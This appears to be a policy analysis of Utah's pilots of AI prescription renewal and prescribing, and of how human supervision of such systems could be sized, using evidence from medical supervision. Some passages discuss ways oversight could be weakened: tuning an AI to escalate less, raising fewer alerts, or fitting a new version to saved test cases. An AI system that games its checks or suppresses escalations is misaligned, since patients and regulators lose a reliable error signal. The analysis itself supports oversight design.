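In May 2026, the state published data from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician reviewer agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first reviewer wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

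Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation, but no findings have appeared yet.

The 97% figure should be read cautiously because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% that the first approved, and had asked for more information at the same 9% rate, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring only if the physicians agree with each other for good reasons, and an agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

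In 3% of the recommended renewals, neither physician was satisfied. At 500 renewals a month, that would be 15 prescriptions that two company physicians in a row would not have issued without more information. A physician may ask for a lab result without having found a mistake, and the early disagreements seem to have been mild. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, rates the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

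The escalations are the closest equivalent to a resident calling the attending. Physicians judged 69% of them appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious, so about 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. For a new system, escalating too often is the better error, because failing to escalate is more dangerous. Missed escalations would be among the renewals the system recommended.

### Legion, acne and the state of things in late 2026

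Utah's second pilot is narrower and has firmer rules. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for non-controlled psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce lists "hard stops" that send the patient straight to a human clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
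|---|---|---|
| Physicians check before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Above 98% |
| Physicians check after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Above 99% |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |

Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's five-month figures would fail the first test, at either 91% or the more generous 97%. The state may count agreement differently in the two pilots, but the companies appear to face quite different standards for much the same job. A strict agreement threshold also has a weakness when the company pays the reviewers, because a reviewer who raises fewer objections helps the company pass.

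In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system treats acne, with prices from $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system was already prescribing for some patients that month. Headlines such as *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) are accurate but easy to misread, because physicians still review the AI's work even though the patient doesn't visit a doctor.

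A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, even for acne. When Doctronic's system renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient and made the diagnosis. Nolla's system has to determine whether the patient has acne.

Utah seems to have learned from its first contract, with Doctronic. That contract's 12 months began at signing, so Doctronic lost more than two months before its January launch. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla's parent company, which covers acne, starts the 12 months when the product reaches customers. It also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the office, to check the company's data, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service.

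*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots as of October 9, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The October launches also included postpartum physical therapy and brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

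Tanner's report shows that Doctronic was still in phase one in November 2026, ten months after launch. Either the pilot hadn't reached 250 patients or the state was holding it back. The original 12 months ran out in October, so the company presumably got the one extension its contract allows.

### How much 250 cases can show

If the AI makes an error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 250 cases in phase one, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So a perfect record in phase one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1.2%, or about six bad prescriptions a month if the AI handles 500 renewals a month.

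This assumes that the physicians notice every error in front of them. If they notice half, the limit doubles to about 2.4%.

Rare errors are even harder to find. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 22% chance of turning up in the first 250. By the end of phase two, after 1,250 cases, the chance is 71%. Phase two therefore provides most of the information, but by the time a physician finds an error in that phase, the patient may have been taking the pills for days.

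In phase three, spot checks can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the system issues 500 renewals a month and 0.5% of them contain an error, which is two or three a month. A 5% sample is 25 cases, and it will contain an error in about 12% of months. Doubling the sample to 10% raises this to 22%. Over a year, the system would make about 30 errors, and reviewers checking 5% of cases would have a 22% chance of seeing none of them.

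How much reviewers can learn from a sample like this depends mostly on how many cases they read, not on the percentage. Five percent of 50,000 renewals is 2,500 cases, which is plenty, but 5% of 500 is only 25, which is too few to learn much from. For a small pilot, a minimum number of cases a month would make more sense than a percentage, with extra checks on the drugs that can do the most harm. Physicians could read every blood thinner renewal and a handful of those for allergy pills.

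### The same mistake in every patient

The calculations so far assume that errors occur at random, but software errors often don't. Suppose the system always misses one drug interaction, and one patient in 1,000 takes that pair of drugs. At 500 renewals a month, such a patient would come up about once every two months, and a 5% sample would include only one in 20 of these cases. It would take 40 months on average for a reviewer to see one, which is longer than the pilot's maximum of 24 months.

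At 50,000 renewals a month, the same fault would probably show up in the sample within the first month, but it would affect about 50 patients a month until somebody fixed it. A resident with the same gap in her knowledge would put only her own patients at risk, and another attending might not have the same gap.

But a repeated software fault is also easier to deal with once somebody finds it. The company can search its logs for every patient who takes both drugs and contact them all. Doctronic's contract requires it to log every decision point, which should make this possible. A hospital probably couldn't do the same for a mistake that 200 residents make out of habit.

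### What happens when the model changes

A resident's good record is evidence about their future work because the same person will be doing it. An AI system's record applies to a particular version, which the company can replace overnight. If an update raised the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the system would go from two or three bad renewals a month to ten. In about 60% of months, a sample of 25 cases would contain no errors, so the reviewers would see nothing wrong.

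Doctronic's contract describes the company's plans to feed clinical outcomes back into training and to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly. The contract doesn't require the system to return to an earlier phase after an update, although the state can change the terms or end the pilot at any time. Mello uses the term "scope creep" for a version of this problem, in which a vendor may be able to change a tool significantly after a health system has adopted it, without the scrutiny that the original got. The update rule in the framework by Morrell and colleagues leaves a similar gap.

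The system will likely escalate fewer renewals in future. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the renewals it now escalates too cautiously. The state has welcomed the caution and is in no hurry to reduce it. A tuned system would have to identify the 31% of escalations that were unnecessary and keep escalating the other 69%. The escalated cases are the hardest ones for the system, and its record so far comes from leaving them to a physician.

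The standard reply is to re-test the system after every change. Part of this is easy with software. The company could save all the cases from the first two phases, along with the right answers, and run each new version through them before release, whereas a resident could not see the same 1,250 patients again every few months. The next batch of real patients could then go back to full physician review. Reviewing 250 cases would usually reveal a serious deterioration, since at an error rate of 2% the chance of seeing at least one error is more than 99%.

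Re-testing has practical problems, though. At 500 patients a month, phases one and two take two and a half months, so a company that updated its system every month and started over each time would never reach phase three. One compromise is to require less testing for smaller changes, but it's difficult to know in advance which changes are small. Rewording one line of a language model's instructions can alter how it handles cases the line doesn't mention.

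Limiting how often the system may change would probably be better. The company could release a new version two or three times a year, with a full re-test each time. Between releases, it could make emergency changes only if they made the system more cautious, such as removing a drug from the list. However, patients would wait longer for improvements.

If the company can see the saved cases, it can adjust the system until it passes, so an outside evaluator should hold back at least some of them. Replaying an old conversation is an imperfect test because a new version may ask different questions that the patient isn't there to answer. The saved cases also include only faults that physicians have already noticed, so they wouldn't catch a new kind of error.

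## Supervision ratios and how much one person can review

Medicine usually uses supervision ratios to protect the time a supervisor needs to review work, such as a physician checking 250 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy. Anesthesia has some of the most detailed rules, and researchers have tested how they work in practice.

### Medicare's limit of four operations

An anesthesiologist can collect Medicare fees for several operations at once while nurse anesthetists give the anesthetics, an arrangement called medical direction. Under eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2026), she may direct at most four operations at the same time, and she has seven duties to each patient:

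1. Examine and evaluate the patient beforehand.
2. Prescribe the anesthesia plan.
3. Take part in the most demanding steps, including putting the patient under (induction) and waking them up (emergence).
4. Make sure a qualified person does whatever she doesn't do herself.
5. Monitor the anesthetic at frequent intervals.
6. Stay physically present and available for emergencies.
7. Provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

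An anesthesiologist may direct anesthesia for more than four operations at once, but Medicare then pays her much less for each. CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), a revision of Medicare's claims manual, lists the rates. Each operation is worth a fixed number of base units plus one time unit for every 15 minutes. An anesthesiologist who directs two to four operations at once gets half the full fee for each. If she directs more than four, she gets only three units per operation, plus one more if she can document that she was present for induction.

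If a two-hour operation has five base units, the full fee is 13 units. An anesthesiologist who does one such operation alone earns 13 units, and one who directs four at once earns 26. If she adds a fifth, her total drops to between 15 and 20. Medicare therefore gives her a strong incentive to direct four operations at once, but no more.

*Anesthesia and Pain Management*, from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, also classifies a case as "medical supervision," paid at the lower rate, when the anesthesiologist hasn't performed all seven duties. For residents, the teaching rules cover at most two concurrent cases.

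Two details of the Medicare rule are worth copying for AI. The limit counts all the anesthesiologist's patients, including those with other insurance, and she can't treat anyone else while supervising them, with limited exceptions such as a brief emergency nearby. Without similar conditions, a physician could review prescriptions for three AI companies at once, or approve them between her own appointments. The rule's weakness is that the anesthesiologist documents her own compliance.

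### State caps on physician assistants

State caps on PAs are much cruder. California doubled its cap from four PAs per physician to eight on January 1, 2026, but the cap doesn't require the physician to spend a set amount of time on review. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, links the increase to workforce shortages and notes that California had previously allowed eight only for in-home evaluations. According to the state's Physician Assistant Board, the legislature declared in the same law that it intends to study how other states' practice agreements affect patient care, so it raised the cap before doing the study.

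The effect of a supervision limit depends on how it counts people as well as on the number it sets. California's limit applies to PAs supervised "at any one time", according to the statutory text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 3516* (2026). On its face, that would let a physician supervise eight PAs in the morning and a different eight in the afternoon. Texas doesn't limit supervision itself, but a physician there may delegate prescribing to at most seven PAs and advanced practice nurses, "or their full-time equivalent", according to the Texas Medical Board's *Supervision and Prescriptive Delegation*. Fourteen half-time PAs would therefore be within the limit. The Texas limit also has exceptions for practice in facilities and for medically underserved populations.

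States are moving toward no cap on how many physician assistants (PAs) one physician can supervise. *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021), from the health policy research group KFF, counted 15 jurisdictions without a cap in June 2021. Kansas will drop its cap on January 1, 2027 and let each practice choose its own number, according to *Kansas Moves from ‘Supervision’ to ‘Collaboration and Closer to an Optimal Practice* (2026) from AAPA, which represents PAs. AAPA (2026) lists the absence of a ratio among its nine criteria for a modern state law. Pennsylvania caps the number at six, Texas at seven and California at eight for broadly similar work, which looks more like the result of political bargaining than measurement.

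### Needed in two rooms at once

Anesthesia has a clearer reason for a ratio, because the anesthesiologist can't be in two operating rooms at the same time. Suppose each room needs her 10% of the time, independently of the others. With *n* rooms, the chance that two or more need her at any given moment is

1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

Here 0.9ⁿ is the chance that no room needs her, and the last term is the chance that exactly one does. Someone has to wait 1% of the time with two rooms, 5% with four and 19% with eight. Going from four rooms to eight doubles her work but more than triples the time when someone has to wait.

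Real operating rooms do worse than this because they tend to need the anesthesiologist at the same time. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They marked the minutes in each operation when an anesthesiologist should be present, such as induction, emergence or a prolonged drop in oxygen. For each of 202 workdays, they then calculated whether a given number of anesthesiologists could have covered all those minutes by filling in for one another. They defined a lapse as at least five minutes with too few anesthesiologists.

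With two rooms per anesthesiologist, there would have been at least one lapse on 35% of days. With three rooms, the figure was 99%.

The problem occurred at the start of the day. On at least 96% of days, the number of rooms needing an anesthesiologist peaked by 8 a.m., because many first operations began at about the same time. Each first operation took an average of 22 minutes of the anesthesiologist's time. If she had four rooms all ready at 7:30 and no help, the last patient would wait 66 minutes.

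If each of the 24 rooms had needed help at random 10% of the time, independently of the others, 12 anesthesiologists covering for one another would have run short less than one-millionth of the time. When Epstein and Dexter excluded the period up to 8 a.m., lapses with three rooms per anesthesiologist fell from 99% of days to 14%, or to 62% once they counted the staff needed to cover breaks. With two rooms per anesthesiologist, lapses almost disappeared.

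Epstein and Dexter calculated these lapses from schedules and didn't observe any patient left without an anesthesiologist. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead objected that in practice a case sometimes waits until the anesthesiologist is free, and that colleagues help one another. The calculation already allowed for help from colleagues, and Epstein and Dexter acknowledged that a lapse might only cause a delay. Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, writing from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, also criticized the method and called parts of the regulations opaque.

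The nurse anesthetists' association, AANA, has used the 35% figure to argue that anesthesiologists collect fees for direction they don't fully provide. The study can't show that, since the anesthesiologists may have started some operations late instead. Epstein and Dexter also left out false alarms and many milder problems that would prompt a call, so the real demand for supervisors may have been higher. Some of their colleagues thought it was lower, because an experienced nurse anesthetist doesn't need a physician in the room for a straightforward induction.

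A reviewer of AI decisions could face a similar rush. Refill requests might pile up on Monday mornings, or a prescription database might go down and cause the AI to escalate every case at once. Average workload is a poor guide to staffing for these surges. An earlier French simulation, which Epstein and Dexter set out to test, found that one spare anesthesiologist with no assigned rooms greatly reduced lapses. A spare reviewer on call might similarly reduce lapses in AI oversight.

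### Whether a higher ratio harms patients

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*. They used records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each anesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery. They then compared 578,815 patients, matched on their own characteristics, the operation and the hospital. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

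| Operations the anesthesiologist covered | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Both increases over the first row were statistically significant. About one more patient in every 145 was harmed in the bottom row than in the top row. That is a small difference in risk for any one patient, but if the ratio caused it, more than 450 of the 67,010 patients in the last group were harmed as a result.

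The higher ratios may not have caused the harm. Hospitals didn't assign ratios at random, and matching corrects only for differences that the records contain. For example, a hospital that stretches its anesthesiologists may also be short of nurses on the wards. The study also doesn't show whether busy anesthesiologists missed errors, arrived late or did something else worse. It does suggest that four isn't a safe threshold, because every patient in the table was within Medicare's limit and the rate of harm was already rising below it.

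*Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (2019) found no significant overall difference in deaths or complications when surgeons ran overlapping operations. But among patients with a high predicted risk, 5.8% died when their surgery overlapped with another, against 4.7% when it didn't. A single supervision ratio for all patients could easily be too strict for some and too loose for others. Similarly, a person reviewing an AI's work might safely handle far more acne prescriptions than blood thinner renewals.

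### One supervisee with any number of patients

A cap on how many PAs a physician can supervise also limits how many patients the physician is responsible for, because a PA can see only so many in a day. Seven full-time PAs who each see 20 patients a day see 140 in total. An AI system has no such limit, so a physician could supervise one AI system, stay well within California's cap of eight, and be responsible for 100,000 patients.

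Texas's cap counts clinicians in full-time equivalents, and an AI system could be counted the same way. If 20 patients a day is one full-time job, a system that handles 2,000 counts as 100 clinicians and is far over the cap. Since this conversion is based on the number of patients, lawmakers might as well cap that number directly.

Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, argue that ratios also limit how many patients one mistake can reach, and that AI could undermine this limit. They write about hospital nursing, where a ratio of one nurse to four patients means that a tired nurse's mistake reaches four people at most. Another nurse is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and a colleague may notice it at the next handover. If software takes over part of the work and acts without approval at each step, one misjudgment could reach every patient it serves.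 This could happen even if the software made fewer mistakes than any nurse, and the ward would still report the same ratio.

Their paper is an editorial, and they present these risks as hypotheses. They say they would be proved wrong if harmful events were as scattered across patients and shifts in units that use such systems as in comparable units that don't.

Even in human teams, meeting a staffing ratio doesn't guarantee enough staff. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 UK hospitals in which 82% of wards met the recommended ratio during the day, but the hospitals were still about 12% short of the hours needed for direct nursing care.

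The objection Park and Newbold take most seriously comes from the nursing researcher Linda Aiken, who said in 2018 that she couldn't name a technology that had saved nurses any time. If AI is like earlier technologies, it will create work for nurses and the ratios will remain useful. Park and Newbold reply that earlier technologies needed an operator, whereas these systems are built to run without one. That's true of the software alone, but a law requiring a person to review its decisions would make an operator necessary again, and Aiken's observation could then hold for AI too.

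Park and Newbold also describe a case in which one person could safely oversee many machines. Toyota required its machines to stop and alert a worker when something went wrong, so one worker could tend a whole row. Doctronic's system in Utah similarly escalated 28% of renewals to a physician. At that rate, 2,000 requests a day would produce 560 escalations, which would occupy three and a half physicians full time at three minutes each.

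This works only if the machine can detect that something has gone wrong. A loom can stop when a thread breaks because the break is easy to detect, but an AI system that has misread a medication list may have no sign of the error and would continue working.

### Counting minutes

A more useful measure for AI is the time a reviewer has for each decision. If a system makes 2,000 prescribing decisions during an eight-hour shift and one physician has to approve them all, she has 14.4 seconds for each, with no breaks. That might be enough to read the drug name and dose, but probably not to compare them with the patient's other medicines and recent lab results.

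At three minutes per decision, the same work takes 100 hours, or 12.5 physicians. If each can concentrate on review for only six of the eight hours, it takes about 17. The general formula is:

reviewers = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per decision ÷ minutes available per reviewer

Three minutes is only an assumption. A regulator could estimate the right figure for each kind of drug by measuring how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch at different speeds.

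Companies will want to cut review because physicians' time is expensive. If a physician costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, which is more than the starting price of Nolla's acne treatment, $4.99 a month. The company can raise its price, review fewer cases or review them faster.

One physician responsible for 2,000 decisions can either glance at each for 14 seconds or review 160 of them (8%) carefully. If careful review catches 80% of the errors in that sample, it would catch 6.4% of all errors. Glancing at everything therefore protects more patients if a glance catches more than 6.4% of errors, which is a low threshold. But the careful sample gives a much better estimate of how often the system is wrong, and a company that reports "100% physician review" based on 14-second glances is likely to mislead people about how safe its product is.

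### What to cap, and how companies could get around it

There are at least three plausible units for an AI ratio:

| Unit | What it would control | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | A reviewer's total load | Bundle several decisions into one "case", or average over a day so that a slow morning permits a rushed afternoon |
| Minimum time per case | The speed of each approval | Leave the case open while doing something else, or open ten cases at once and let the clocks run together |
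| Simultaneous alerts | How often two patients need the same reviewer | Make the AI raise fewer alerts, or hold them in a queue so that they never count as simultaneous |

A cap on cases per hour is the easiest to enforce, since the software already logs every approval. The law would have to define a case as one decision about one drug and apply the cap to each hour separately. It would also have to count the reviewer's combined work for all companies, as Medicare does with an anesthesiologist's patients.

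A minimum review time is probably the weakest unit to use on its own, though it is the most tempting. Rules for trainee therapists already count hours of supervision, but a therapist who meets with a supervisor for an hour will normally spend it discussing clients, whereas a physician reviewing alone on a screen can read her email until a three-minute timer runs out. A minimum also makes reviewers spend longer than they need to on easy cases, which leaves less time for hard ones.

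A limit on simultaneous alerts suits AI that works in real time, such as a system that monitors patients in intensive care. The limit is risky because the easiest way to comply is to make the AI less likely to call for help, and a supervisor needs it to call readily. Someone would have to check a sample of the cases in which the AI raised no alert, to see whether it should have.

Whichever unit lawmakers choose, they also need to decide what happens when every reviewer is at the limit. In the practice that Abouleish and Stead describe, the operation waits until an anesthesiologist is free. An AI system could likewise hold each prescription until a reviewer has time. The company would then have a reason to hire enough reviewers, because its customers would notice the delays. A day's wait for a routine renewal does little harm if the patient asks before the pills run out. For urgent treatment,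 the rule would need to include a quick way to pass the patient to another clinician.

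## Whether supervising clinicians catch errors

Extra time for review protects patients only if the reviewer uses it to find mistakes, and for most kinds of medical supervision nobody knows how often that happens. Researchers have usually measured something easier: whether patients did better when supervision was added, how many planted errors a second nurse noticed, or how patients fared before and after a state dropped a supervision rule.

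### Adding a supervisor

The most direct test, published in 2018, ran for nine months on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital. Under standard supervision, residents saw previously admitted patients on rounds without the attending physician, who was available if needed. Under increased supervision, the attending joined those rounds. Each of the 22 attendings worked under both arrangements, in random order.

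The researchers found 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending joined rounds and 107.6 when she didn't. That's 15% fewer, or about one fewer error for every 60 patient-days. But the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the attending's presence had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five.

Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarized the trial for colleagues, concluded that having the attending on rounds doesn't improve safety. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, because it can't rule out a 15% drop in errors, which would be well worth having. Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose program stresses residents' autonomy, so other hospitals might get a different result.

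Closer supervision also had drawbacks. Interns (first-year residents) spoke less on rounds when the attending was there, and the share who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%. But all 20 attendings who answered the survey rated the quality of care favorably when they had joined rounds, compared with 16 when they hadn't. Supervisors' own impressions are evidently a poor guide to whether they are preventing errors.

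*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested a more expensive kind of supervision at a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia. The trial randomly assigned each week of a year to one of two arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist, a physician who specializes in intensive care, stayed in the unit all night, examined new patients and took charge of everyone's care. In the others, residents staffed the unit at night and could phone an intensivist at home.

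The intensivist's presence made no detectable difference to deaths or length of stay. Among the 1,598 patients, 19% of those who had an intensivist there on their first night died in the unit, compared with 18% of those who did not. Stays were no shorter with an intensivist there, even for the sickest patients or in the months when the residents were newest.

The trial compared a supervisor in the building with a supervisor on the phone, so it does not show that residents can manage without supervision at night. In both arrangements, residents were expected to go over every new admission and every crisis with a more senior physician within an hour, by phone if necessary. On a typical night without an on-site intensivist, the intensivists at home took two calls, and the fellows (physicians in advanced training) took another two.

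The study was also too small to determine the effect on deaths. The confidence interval runs from 10% fewer deaths to 28% more. In a unit where 18% of patients die, a 10% reduction would be 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 intensive care units. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in the 22 units where intensivists didn't routinely care for patients during the day, but not in the 27 where they were already closely involved by day. Adding a supervisor may help mostly where there is little supervision already, which would make the null results from well-staffed teaching hospitals unsurprising.

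### Procedures and everything else

Reviews that pool many studies are more favorable to supervision than these two trials. One review covered 24 controlled studies of trainees, found by searching the literature from 1966 to 2010, and concluded that closer supervision improved results for patients or for training. An independent appraisal, *The effect of clinical supervision on patient and residency education outcomes* (2013), advised caution because the reviewers might have missed relevant studies and the ones they found were of limited quality. Many weren't randomized, and they lacked an objective measure of how much supervision took place.

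A later meta-analysis of 32 studies found the clearest benefit in hands-on procedures. Patients' risk of death was 32% lower when a supervisor was directly involved in surgery, and direct supervision of other invasive procedures was associated with a 67% lower risk of complications. Nearly all the studies were about physicians, and the reviewers found little evidence either way for other professions.

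These figures may overstate the effect, because attendings don't choose which operations to supervise at random. An operation that a resident does alone at 3 a.m. differs from a scheduled one in more ways than the attending's absence. But a large benefit is plausible for procedures, since the supervisor sees what the trainee sees as it happens and can take over before a mistake does much damage. On a ward round, there may be no visible mistake to catch, because the error might be a test that nobody thought to order.

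Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, examined whether supervision leads clinicians to follow good practice more closely and their patients to recover better. Supervision improved how clinicians delivered care in 12 of 14 studies, but it improved patients' health in only three of six and changed patients' experience in none of three.

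In resuscitation, feedback from supervisors has improved technique more clearly than patient outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, supervisors reviewed the recorded data with the team, which then did deeper and better-timed chest compressions at the next arrest. In a study of 746 arrests in adults, this made no difference to how many patients recovered well neurologically. In a study of 119 arrests in children, the odds of a good recovery more than doubled, but the confidence interval ranged from almost no effect to nearly six times the odds.

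Eight of the 17 studies compared a single group before and after supervision began, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the improvement. Some of the largest effects came from a program for nurses in Africa in which the supervisors themselves scored the nurses' work.

### What malpractice files can show

For *Medical Errors Involving Trainees*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2007) had physicians review random samples of closed malpractice files from five US insurers. The physicians found 889 cases in which an error had injured a patient, and trainees had played an important part in 240 of them. The reviewers judged that a lack of supervision contributed to 54% of the trainee cases and 7% of the others. Usually, an attending had failed to supervise a resident.

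Much of the gap between 54% and 7% comes from how the comparison was made, so it is less damning than it looks. The other cases mostly involved fully trained physicians, who normally work without a supervisor, so few of them could involve a failure of supervision. The reviewers also knew that the patients had been harmed, and hindsight makes it easy to decide that someone senior should have been there.

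The bigger problem is that malpractice files contain only the cases that went wrong, so they don't show how much of residents' overall work was done without adequate supervision. If the share was 54%, the same as among harmful errors, that would suggest supervision made no difference. If it was only 10%, inadequately supervised work would have been about ten times as likely to end in a harmful error.

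The data are also old. The errors happened between 1979 and 2001, and supervision problems were already less common in the later years. A newer analysis of insurance claims, CRICO's *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (2020), still found that claims against trainees often involved inadequately supervised procedures. This fits the meta-analysis, in which supervision helped most with procedures.

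Trainees make more errors than attendings even when a supervisor is present. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, published in December 2025, found that medication errors during surgery at one hospital were rare, at about 0.1% of cases, but markedly more common when a resident or intern gave the anesthetic under an attending than when an attending gave it. So supervision didn't bring trainees up to the attendings' level, though it may have prevented many errors. The study relied on staff to report errors, so it may have missed more of the attendings' errors, because an attending working alone has nobody beside her to notice them.

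### Jobs where errors can be counted

None of these studies reports what share of errors supervisors catch. That share is easier to measure when a second person rechecks one specific item, such as a scan or a syringe.

Even in radiology, which seems like the ideal case, audits show little about how many errors supervisors catch. At many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the overnight scans, the emergency department acts on the resident's report, and an attending radiologist re-reads the same images in the morning. Audits typically find serious disagreement in only a few percent of cases or fewer. This is reassuring about the residents, but a 1% disagreement rate could mean that residents make serious errors in 1% of cases and attendings catch them all, or that residents make them in 2% of cases and attendings catch half. The attending also often has the resident's report in front of her,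 which may steer her towards the same conclusion.

Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, studied two Boston hospitals and found that staff intercepted 48% of errors made when a physician ordered a drug, but none of those made when a nurse gave it. Pharmacists and nurses had several chances to spot a bad order, but no one was left to check the nurse who gave the drug. The true interception rate for ordering errors was probably lower than 48%, because that figure leaves out errors that both the staff and the researchers missed.

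*How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?* (Cina, Gandhi and colleagues, 2006) came closer to measuring a true catch rate. Technicians at one hospital filled about 140,000 doses, and pharmacists checked them as usual. The researchers then looked for errors the pharmacists had missed. Technicians had made mistakes in 3.6% of the doses, and the pharmacists caught 79% of those. That's a good rate, but more than 1,000 wrong doses would still have left the pharmacy. This was also about the easiest kind of checking, because a pharmacist can compare the drug directly with the order.

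Most of the other catch rates come from simulations in which researchers plant the errors. For *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson assigned emergency and intensive care nurses to check drugs alone or in pairs. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a newer trial that Westbrook's team ran with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff did an exercise on giving an opioid safely.

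| Check | Share of errors caught | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists checking technicians' doses (real) | 79% | Cina and colleagues |
| One nurse (simulated) | 66% | Westbrook |
| Two nurses checking independently (simulated) | 78% | Westbrook |
| One nurse (simulated) | Errors found in 9% of sessions | Douglass and colleagues |
| Two nurses (simulated) | Errors found in 33% of sessions | Douglass and colleagues |
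| Staff giving an opioid (simulated) | 55% for a wrong drug, 55% for a documented allergy | *Opioid Room of Horrors* |

Detection rates vary widely, probably mostly because some planted errors were harder to spot than others. There is no general catch rate for nurses or for anyone else. In another simulation, with chemotherapy nurses, detection ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the type of error and the checklist. The checkers in these studies never came close to finding every error, even though they were checking one drug for one patient.

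### Why a second check adds less than expected

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. If each nurse independently misses a fraction *m* of errors, both will miss a fraction *m*² of them. A nurse who catches 66.3% of errors misses 33.7%, so two such nurses working independently should together miss about 11% and catch about 89%.

In the trial by Westbrook's team, pairs caught 77.7%. The gap between theory and practice depended heavily on experience:

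| Nurses | One nurse caught | Two should catch, if their misses are unrelated | Two actually caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| 5 years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

(The third column assumes that both nurses in a pair catch errors at the average rate for their group.)

Experienced pairs came close to the theoretical figure. Less experienced pairs did no better than one nurse alone and may have done worse, although the drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance.

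Westbrook's favored explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. A nurse has less reason to check a syringe carefully when she knows a colleague will check it next. Less experienced nurses caught about a quarter more errors when checking alone than when checking first of two. Another likely reason is that some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so two nurses often miss the same ones.

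Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to spot a planted error when working in pairs. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, which would make it consistent with the table. As a team, the pair still caught more errors than a nurse working alone.

Those pairs also followed the rules, which nurses seldom do in practice. Westbrook's team had earlier watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, in which neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. Only 1% of the 3,563 got one. Two nurses checked another 92.5%, but one gave the other information such as the drug's name, and confirming what a colleague has just said is a much weaker test.

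Double checks by a second nurse had no detectable effect on the error rate. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The hospital's paperwork would have shown excellent compliance. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes.

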